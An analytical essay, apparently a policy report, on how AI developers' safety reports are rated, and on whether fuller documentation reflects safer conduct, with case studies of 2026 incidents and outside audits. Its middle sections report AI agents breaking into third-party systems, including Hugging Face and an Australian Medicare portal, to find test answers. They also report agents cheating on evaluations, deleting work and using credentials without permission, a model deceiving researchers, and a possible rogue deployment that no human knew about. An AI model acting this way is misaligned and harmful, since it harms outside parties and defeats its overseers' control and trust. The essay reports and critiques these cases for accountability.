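| Grading of safety frameworks | Policy | 65 | Seven levels, from 0% to 100% | Set by the researchers | Four researchers |
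| AI Transparency Atlas | Public documentation on a model | 36 | Detailed, mentioned or absent | Heaviest for safety topics | Three AI models |
| Evaluation Cards | Documentation of a benchmark | 28 | Filled in or empty | Equal | Software |

#### Scores for companies

Of the company ratings, the Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to measuring completeness. In its latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

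The average had been 58 in 2024. Some companies have since become more secretive, but the questions also became harder, and it isn't possible to tell from the two averages how much of the 17-point fall came from each. Among the companies that became more secretive, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The questions changed because the first two editions used the 100 indicators that Bommasani and colleagues proposed as the contents of a transparency report, while Wan and colleagues kept only nine of them unchanged. They deliberately made several of the others stricter.

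Weighting every indicator equally also affects the ranking. Only ten of the 100 indicators fall under the headings for the model's risks and safeguards, so a company could omit all ten and still score 90. Google scored 41 and OpenAI scored 35, but OpenAI earned seven of those ten points and Google earned three. If the ten counted triple, OpenAI would lead Google by 40.8% to 39.2%. Someone who cares mainly about safety would have good reason to prefer that ranking.

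The Future of Life Institute's index comes out more often and covers much more than disclosure. For the July 2026 edition, the reviewers used public evidence up to 3 June and companies' answers to a survey. Of the nine companies, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only one of the six domains, information sharing, measures something close to completeness. Anthropic got a B+ for it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. The overall grades are lower because reviewers also considered things like governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They criticised companies for military work and for weakening promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with those weakened promises. A company's overall grade could therefore fall in a year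 when its reports improved.

The grades are not safety certificates for individual models either, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. (The similarly named index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) does test models, on how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, and doesn't grade documents.)

#### Scores for policies and documentation

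Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compared 12 developers' safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each developer on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and the median developer 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These grades are for promises, so they don't show whether a developer's reports are complete. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards because the cards vary so much in depth, because including everything a company publishes could favour large companies, and because they wanted to assess standing commitments rather than what a company did on one occasion. Anthropic's grades are also out of date,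 since the company has replaced the version they assessed.

Mamirov and colleagues wanted a scoring method cheap enough to run on hundreds of models. Their software searches the web for information on each item, and three AI models vote on how well the results cover it. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while smaller ones mostly scored between 40% and 65%.

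The weights favour safety. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the score and critical risks for 20%, while hardware, software and energy use together count for 5%. (The paper describes 23 items, but its table of weights lists 36.) This weighting reveals some serious gaps. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety are worth four points each, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 148 on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

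But no item is essential. A developer could say nothing about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or about cyberattacks, and still score 90%. That would be strange for a frontier safety report, although the Atlas is also meant for small models that pose neither danger.

Scoring documents is slow work for people because section names vary so much. In the same project, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation for five frontier models and 100 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them, so a grader who finds nothing under "Intended use" can't assume that the developer left the information out. A common template like the one NIST has drafted would help, even if most of its headings stayed optional.

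Evaluation Cards have the lowest scores, with three of 28 fields (10.7%) filled in for the median benchmark. Software gathers the information from catalogues, repositories and papers, so an empty field could mean that nobody published the detail or that the software failed to find it. Ghosh and colleagues don't expect every field to be filled in and argue that a partial record is still useful for comparison, so a low score is better treated as a reason to look for the missing details than as a failure.

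Their comparison of developers with outsiders is more worrying. When a developer and an outside party had reported matching results, outsiders gave the settings needed to repeat the test in 16.6% of cases, and developers essentially never did. Developers know those settings, so the software's limits would have to affect developers' reports far more than outsiders' to explain the whole difference.

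### The same developer under different instruments

| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Safety framework | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 20% | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C | B- |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F | D |

Anthropic ranks first in this group and xAI last on every instrument, which is some evidence that the instruments measure something real. The order of the other companies depends on the instrument's design. OpenAI is within one point of Anthropic on its safety framework but 11 points behind on transparency. It earned only two transparency points that Anthropic didn't, for its bug bounty programme and its policy on deleting users' data.

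Google's framework scored 20%, one point below Meta's, although the AI Safety Index gives Google a C and Meta a D+. AI Lab Watch, which also scores developers on safety, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they rewarded explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes in some detail how the company models threats and monitors a model after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two projects also gave credit for work such as safety research and model cards, where Google does better.

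The largest disagreement is over xAI, which scored 14 on the Transparency Index and about 80% in the Atlas. Timing explains some of the gap, since the Transparency Index assessed Grok 3 and the Atlas assessed the later Grok 4.1. The two also score different items. A third of the Transparency Index covers the data, labour, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and xAI earned almost nothing there. The Atlas gives points for stating the model's inputs, outputs, version and release date, which almost any developer can do.

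Even so, 80% is hard to believe. Campsie and colleagues write that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with an extensive model card. If they are right, the Atlas gave xAI one of its highest scores before the company had published a substantial safety report. The AI graders may have inflated that score by being too generous.

Ratings of companies' environmental and social records disagree for similar reasons. A percentage means little without the unit, the items and the date, so anyone who quotes one should include all three.

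### How far graders agree

In the Transparency Index, two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the other 138 by discussion. Agreement was about 85% in the two earlier editions, so the clearer indicators may have helped.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Before companies replied, the average score was about 31 out of 100. Two graders who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time, mostly because both would usually withhold the point. The real graders closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement. This is good for work of this kind, but they still disagreed on an average of nearly 11 points per company.

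Companies' replies moved the scores by about as much. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. Anthropic finished five points ahead of Google, but Google wrote its own submission, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's from public sources. Scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, so differences of a few points shouldn't decide anything important.

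The framework grades involve finer judgements. Stelling and colleagues give 25% to a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses and 50% to one it "moderately" addresses, and they accept that the boundary isn't always sharp. If the criteria had equal weights, raising three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than a point to a developer's total, which could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

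The AI Safety Index is harder to check because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A company's average of about 2.3 on its scale could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C+, or from four who gave an A and three who gave an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers speak freely, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without saying who gave which.

Readers should also know about graders' ties to the companies they assess. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. That framework then came third of the 12 in SaferAI's grading. The ranking could reflect favouritism, but it is at least as likely that the framework met more of the criteria because the people who wrote them had advised G42.

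### Errors by AI graders

AI graders are attractive because reports are long and human graders are expensive. Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent's search for evidence on the six companies that hadn't submitted reports with their own search. For the average company, the agent missed relevant information that they had found on eight indicators, but found more than they had on 13.

Human graders' mistakes were mostly missed information. The agent missed information too, but it also returned passages that only seemed relevant, and recognising these often took expertise. It was good at finding scattered information about how companies distribute and monitor their models, but weaker on the resources used to build a model. Wan and colleagues think this is because that information requires reading a few documents, such as model cards, in depth. Grading a safety report mostly requires the same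 kind of reading. The agent ran on Claude 4, however, and newer models may well do better.

A passage that only seems relevant is a bigger problem when software also awards the marks, as it does in the Atlas. Mamirov and colleagues use a majority vote of three models to reduce errors. If each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 10%. But voting doesn't help if all three misjudge the same vague paragraph, and models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

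It is cheaper and safer to have AI find the passages and people decide whether they earn the mark. If AI must also award the marks, people should at least check a random sample of items and publish the error rate. They should look especially for undeserved marks, because developers have good reason to report a passage the AI missed but little reason to report a mark they didn't earn.

### Page counts and writing to the rubric

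A report's length is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as completeness. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words of model and system cards and found that Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index that grew out of the same project, gives a word count for each card it summarises. GPT-6 Astra's card, at 28,000 words, was OpenAI's longest in the original collection but shorter than the average system card in that collection.

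OpenAI's card wasn't necessarily less complete, because the cards differ so much in focus and report anything from a handful of tests to dozens. Length doesn't guarantee coverage either. Anthropic scored no points on the Transparency Index for computing resources or for the properties of its training data. Larch could double the length of its report with sample conversations and never mention refusals, and the added length would make the omission harder for readers to notice.

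Padding a report raises its page count more easily than its rubric score, but companies can learn to write for a rubric. In earlier editions of the Transparency Index, a company could earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even one as uninformative as "text generation". Companies now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimised late in training. Regular changes like this make the index harder to game, but they also make scores from different years harder to compare.

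A similar tactic could work on the framework grades, because firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. A developer could raise its score by changing "may consider" to "will" throughout its framework, even if it didn't intend to do anything differently. California's SB 53 discourages this to some extent by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. But the threat of fines could also make developers reluctant to write firm commitments they intend to keep.

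A company that discloses something only to improve its score still informs the public if the item is useful. Taking part in the 2024 edition of the index led companies to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The problem is with items that a company can satisfy with an empty sentence. A good check before adopting an item is to write the least informative answer that would earn the mark and see whether a reader would learn anything from it.

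### What the rating organisations reply

Of the companies that stayed out of the Transparency Index, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

A better objection is that developers don't always have the information. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues now award the point if the company says so and names the supplier that knows. In the Larch example, giving full marks for an item the developer couldn't supply would raise the score from 62.5% to 70%. The higher score is a fair measure of how open the company has been, but it overstates how much the public knows.

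On security, they reply that their items ask for too little detail to help an attacker. Anthropic and Google, which cite security when withholding other information, both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft.

Stelling and colleagues defend the low marks they gave by explaining that they deliberately compared developers with older high-risk industries, which had decades to develop their practices. They argue that developers could already do much better, since a company could reach 54% by copying its competitors. That figure assumes the best practices from 12 frameworks would fit together in one company, which is plausible for most of them but untested.

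They concede the more basic limitation that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A developer could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The Transparency Index and STREAM have the same limitation by design. Asking graders to judge quality as well would make the scores more meaningful but less reliable, because experts disagree more about whether a threshold is sensible than about whether it exists.

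Stelling and colleagues say that the assessments with conflicting rankings "complement rather than contradict each other". Their designs do complement each other, but readers who see only a headline that puts Meta above Google won't learn that. Publishing the individual marks is more helpful, because readers who think that refusals matter more than release dates can then apply their own weights. Stelling and colleagues give the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their marks, in more than 100,000 words, and the Transparency Index also publishes its marks and justifications. The Future of Life Institute publishes a grade for each domain, so readers can reweight the domains but can't undo the weights that each reviewer chose within them.

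## Does a fuller report show safer conduct?

Completeness scores measure how much a developer discloses, but many people who look them up want to know whether the developers that document their models best also handle them most safely.

There are decent reasons to expect companies with fuller reports to act more safely. An engineer who has to describe a safeguard may check whether it works, and Anthropic's staff revised their threat models substantially while drafting the 2025 pilot report. Outsiders can also point out errors in the claims a company publishes. Careful managers will also tend to insist on both good safeguards and good reports, so a good report would be a sign of care even if writing it did not improve safety.

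But the same pattern could have other causes. A large company can afford both safety engineers and people to write about their work, so a good report may mostly show that the company has money. A company with a reputation for responsibility also has a reason to publish long reports, whether or not its safeguards work, because that reputation helps it attract customers and staff.

Candour can even make a careful company look worse. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters in August 2026, The Next Web put the failure in its headline and noted only at the end of the article that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that the company faced growing legal risks after it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. Ranking developers by the amount of bad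 news about them would put both companies below one that had never looked for such problems.

### What a test would need

A proper test would need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on the company's own reports. Existing ratings don't provide one. The AI Safety Index, for example, relies on public evidence and companies' survey answers, so a company that describes its work well will tend to appear responsible.

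Counting incidents has the opposite problem. Suppose Larch and a competitor, Alder, each have 20 serious incidents in a year. Larch searches its records thoroughly, finds 16 and publishes them all. Alder finds four and publishes two. The published figures make Larch look eight times as dangerous, although the two companies are equally dangerous and Larch knows far more about its problems.

Companies also decide for themselves what counts as an incident. OpenAI found that its agents had interacted with four Australian public bodies, but said that one case didn't meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A developer with a different criterion might have counted all four cases as incidents, or none.

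METR's pilot assessment of four companies comes closer to an independent measure, because METR used internal models and non-public information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents may have been able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without any human knowing. This finding about the industry doesn't show whether the company with the best reports had the best-behaved agents. Companies that give evaluators access may also differ from those that don't.

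Even with a perfect measure of conduct, there are too few developers to test reliably whether those with fuller reports behave more safely. METR counted twelve with published safety frameworks, and the AI Safety Index grades nine. If the true correlation between documentation and conduct were 0.5, which would be fairly strong, a study of ten companies would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. An 80% chance would require nearly 30 companies. Frontier developers also hire one another's staff and copy one another's policies, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent companies would.

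Researchers could instead check whether each company's failures became rarer after its reports improved. Comparing a company with its own past would partly address the problem of company size. But Anthropic published the first report in its regular series only in February 2026, and severe harm is rare, so collecting enough outcomes will take years. For now, researchers can learn more about AI developers from individual cases, and would do better to look for a statistical answer in industries with more companies and longer accident records.

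### Eleven months without filters

When Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons "very low" in its February *Risk Report*, its classifiers had been off for nine months on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic closed the gap in April, according to The Next Web. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also kept the conversations out of any review system, so nobody would have noticed the problem in the usual logs.

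A reader of the February report could have learned that Anthropic relied on classifiers. An appendix to Anthropic's report covers monitoring and related safeguards under nine headings, none of which mentions the contractor platforms. A very suspicious reader might have asked what share of conversations the classifiers screened, but Anthropic would have needed to check before it could answer correctly. Outside review wouldn't have helped much either, because METR's reviewers were examining the section on automated research. They had access to non-public material, including answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

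Anthropic's staff described the classifiers at length without finding a large hole in them that was open at the time. This is evidence that writing a report doesn't force a company to check its safeguards. Checking that a safeguard exists is much easier than checking that it runs everywhere it should.

The August disclosure is stronger evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company published the number of people and conversations involved, and changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low". Companies don't seek publicity by making their own past reports look worse, and few outsiders could have discovered the gap if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic also warned of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He added the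 necessary condition that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

Anthropic also investigated whether anyone had exploited the gap. It had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people had typed during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from attempts to test the models' safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations whose content could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

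This makes serious misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged tests, roughly one in ten of the 378 could still be a real problem, even though nothing was found in the 30. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations the screening model missed.

In April an outsider told Anthropic about a related failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors were using its models for work they hadn't been assigned. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. Both episodes suggest that Anthropic responds quickly and reports candidly once it knows about a failure, but that it can take a long time to find out.

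### OpenAI's system card and its agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) states near the top that the new models couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in the company's cybersecurity tests. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for its answers. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and Smalley and Greig.

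| Date in 2026 | What happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment reach the internet without permission, and a team notices some of this | Late August |
| June | Agents break into an Australian Medicare data portal | Late September |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders let the test continue | Late August |
| 5 July | Another alert leads responders to find that agents have compromised an internal service, and they take it offline | Late August |
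| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the system card | 9 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Mid-August | OpenAI learns of the Australian breaches | Late September |

The card left readers uninformed for several reasons. Some OpenAI staff knew about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the card's alignment chapter and its account of the cyber tests mention neither. The card's authors may not have known about them. In its technical report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of what the agents were doing, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

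OpenAI could not have included the Australian breach, which it didn't discover until August. It first saw the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

Much of the activity was also outside the card's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, but a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it (OpenAI, 2026). Both models ran without the public product's safeguards, so even a perfect description of those safeguards would not have shown how well OpenAI contained its models during testing.

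The claim at the top of the card may therefore still be accurate. It concerns particular tests of the GPT-5.6 models, and people can disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But readers would surely want to know about the intrusion when weighing the claim. On 3 August, two weeks after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI added a passage about other security tests to the card but did not add a note about the intrusion to the opening claim.

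#### Admissions and reassurances

The card's admissions have proved more accurate than its reassurances. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor. In one case the model deleted work on three virtual machines that the user hadn't named, and in another it used login credentials without permission. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating in its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute saw attempted cheating in 12% of samples, including a case in which the model ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

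A careful reader could have predicted the kind of failure that followed, though probably not its scale. OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low, but low rates are less reassuring when a company runs huge numbers of agents. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 runs, a million runs will produce about ten such cases.

#### A growing count

On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding a "small number" of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. In early September it confirmed an incident involving a German wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Constantin notes that the EU code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for reporting that kind of event. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), all involving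 unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties, and by early October more than 100.

These figures aren't strictly comparable because the later ones include milder behaviour, such as agents posting unwanted material on other people's websites. But the increase shows that a company's first count of its own failures is best treated as a minimum.

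The Australian case also shows that wanting to write a full report can make conduct worse. OpenAI learned of the breaches in mid-August but didn't notify Medicare until 10 September, explaining that it had wanted time to investigate so it could give the government a full account. The prime minister then made the matter public, and OpenAI apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. Although less complete, a two-line warning in August would have been a much better way to treat the people affected.

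#### Comparing the two companies

Which company seems to document better depends on which documents are compared. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, calls OpenAI's card a light read that lacks many things found in Anthropic's cards. But OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident was fuller than what Anthropic had published about its own three incidents, and Anthropic hasn't named the organisations its agents compromised. This makes it hard to link OpenAI's more serious incident to thinner reporting.

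The two companies' incidents support a different argument for disclosure: it can make other developers safer, whatever it shows about the company that discloses. Anthropic found its own three cases only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search old test records. Anthropic also published the filter gap partly to encourage other developers to look for similar ones.

### A decision that left no system card

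On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

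A rule that requires a report at release would not have revealed this decision, because there was no release. The public learned of it from press reports, which OpenAI confirmed. Other developers may have shelved dangerous models without telling anyone, and someone reading their system cards would give them no credit for it.

Suppose two companies, Larch and Alder, each train five models. Larch shelves two after alarming test results and publishes reassuring model cards for the other three. Alder tests its models badly and publishes reassuring cards for all five. Alder seems to have the better documentation record, and the published cards omit Larch's decision to shelve two models, which was the most responsible thing either company did.

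Shelving a model is better evidence about conduct than a page on safety culture, because the company has to give something up. But OpenAI made this decision under unusual scrutiny. AI executives had been demanding more information about the Hugging Face incident since July, according to Fortune (2026), and Australia's prime minister had revealed the breaches there only days before. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model in those circumstances, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do under less scrutiny. Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

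Periodic reports can cover unreleased models. In its August report, for instance, Anthropic admitted that its unreleased Model 2 hadn't been through the full set of pre-release tests. If a company listed every significant model it trained and decided not to release, with a sentence on the reason, readers could see its cautious decisions as well as its launches.

### What better reporting rules could fix

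The cases suggest five ways a document can give the wrong impression of a company's conduct. Stricter reporting rules would help much more with some than with others.

| Problem | Example | Would a stricter rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July | Yes, if the rule requires recent incidents and near misses |
| Selection | The Australian case that fell below OpenAI's own criterion | Partly, if all developers use the same criterion |
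| The company's own ignorance | The Medicare breach | Only indirectly, by making the company say how it searches for failures |
| Unreleased models | The research prototype in the Hugging Face incident; GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, if reports appear on a schedule and cover internal models |
| A written safeguard that isn't working | Anthropic's classifiers on contractor platforms | Yes, if the company must show that the safeguard runs |

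Omissions can be hard to spot even when a company tries to guard against them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it check the August draft for omissions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account instead. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but kept the redaction. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Anthropic, but its review did tell readers that something important was missing.

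The gap between a written safeguard and a working one is probably the easiest to narrow. Every week, Larch could send a few test messages through each of its platforms that should trigger its filter. If someone switched off the filter on one platform, Larch would find out within days rather than eleven months. Its report could then give the date of the last check and the share of conversations covered, instead of saying that filters are in use.

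### Inferences that hold up

A company's admission of a failure is good evidence that the failure happened, because companies have little reason to invent one. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is, since the company may still be investigating or may play it down. The admission also doesn't show that the company is worse than competitors that haven't reported failures.

Readers can also check a company's promises without inside information. Suppose Larch promises in its safety framework to run a study with human participants for any model that scores above 60% on the biology test. If a model scores 65% and the report contains no such study, Larch either broke its promise or hid the result. There might be an innocent explanation, but Larch should have to give it. Readers can draw the same kind of inference from xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised results.

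Kept promises also count as evidence about conduct. In early September, OpenAI said that within weeks it would publish a process for disclosing misalignment incidents, and it had one by 16 September. That is modest evidence that the company keeps its promises when people are watching.

The absence of reported incidents is stronger evidence of safety when the developer is more likely to find and publish them. Suppose Larch and Alder each had a 50% chance of a serious incident last year. Larch would find and publish such an incident 80% of the time, and Alder only 10% of the time. If neither reports anything, the chance that Larch had one falls to about 17%, while for Alder it falls only to about 47%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of safety unless the developer also explains what it monitors, how many old records it has searched, and who would have noticed a problem.

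## How can outsiders check what a report claims?

Someone has to check a developer's account of how it looks for failures. Larch might write that it monitors every platform and has searched all its old records, but readers would have no way of knowing whether that was true. Companies tend to call any outside help with this checking "external review", but the term covers four different jobs.

| Activity | Access it needs | Statement it can support |
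|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the text | The published report | "The evidence in the report does (or doesn't) support its conclusion" |
| Reviewing the text with confidential evidence | The unredacted report, raw results, and staff who will answer questions | "The confidential evidence supports the conclusion, and the redactions hide nothing that would change it" |
| Repeating the tests | The same version of the model, the questions and settings, and control over the safeguards | "The model gets this score under these conditions" |
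| Auditing procedures | Decision records, logs and interviews | "The company did what its own rules require" |

Larch's score of 48% on its first biology test counted refusals as wrong answers. A reviewer who has only the report can object to this if Larch reported the number of refusals. Otherwise, the reviewer can only point out that the report doesn't explain the scoring. If Larch shared the transcripts from that test, a reviewer would see the refusals immediately.

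Someone who repeats the test exactly as Larch ran it will get about 48% again, which makes a misleading figure look more reliable. To find the mistake, an evaluator has to be free to mark the answers differently or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

An auditor who checks procedures would pass Larch, because Larch followed its own rule. But this auditor is also the most likely of the four to discover that a filter has been off on one platform for months, because the work involves reading logs from the running system.

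### Levels of assurance

Assurance is the confidence that a check gives to people who rely on it. Auditors in other fields commonly offer two levels. For limited assurance, the auditor does a modest amount of work and reports that nothing suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the claim is right, but does not guarantee it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends this into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The paper defines an audit as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit would therefore combine several of the activities in the first table.

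| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
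| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Unredacted safety cases, sample training logs, incident records, staff across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and the right to examine anything | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
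| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels weren't yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026.

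Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can be correct for the system it examined but not for the whole company. Developers run many models and versions, and auditors tend to examine the most visible one. Someone who tested Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on its public products in early 2026 might well have found them working, while they were off on the contractor platforms. A small change to a filter or tool can also make a correct finding out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and those conclusions to lapse when the assumptions no longer hold.

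### METR's first three reviews of Anthropic

Much of the public evidence about how outside checks work in practice comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. Brundage and colleagues count the earliest review, from October 2025, among the first AAL-1 audits, but three of their paper's listed authors worked at METR. Earlier, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

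For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge what the company had removed. Both organisations revised their documents during the review. In the March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. It also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, so it did not rely only on evidence Anthropic had selected.

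METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, which it reviewed in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. A broader flaw was that Anthropic had not considered that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

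METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had done its own evaluation of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic and a critic could therefore both quote the review truthfully, because METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report inadequate. Anyone who quotes a review should say whether the reviewer endorsed the argument or only the conclusion.

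Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence for this review. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report, so readers couldn't tell whether the company could have published a stronger case.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, came out later in May and had different terms. METR had access to the unedited reasoning of the companies' internal models. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

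The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits to correct or add information. This improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval.

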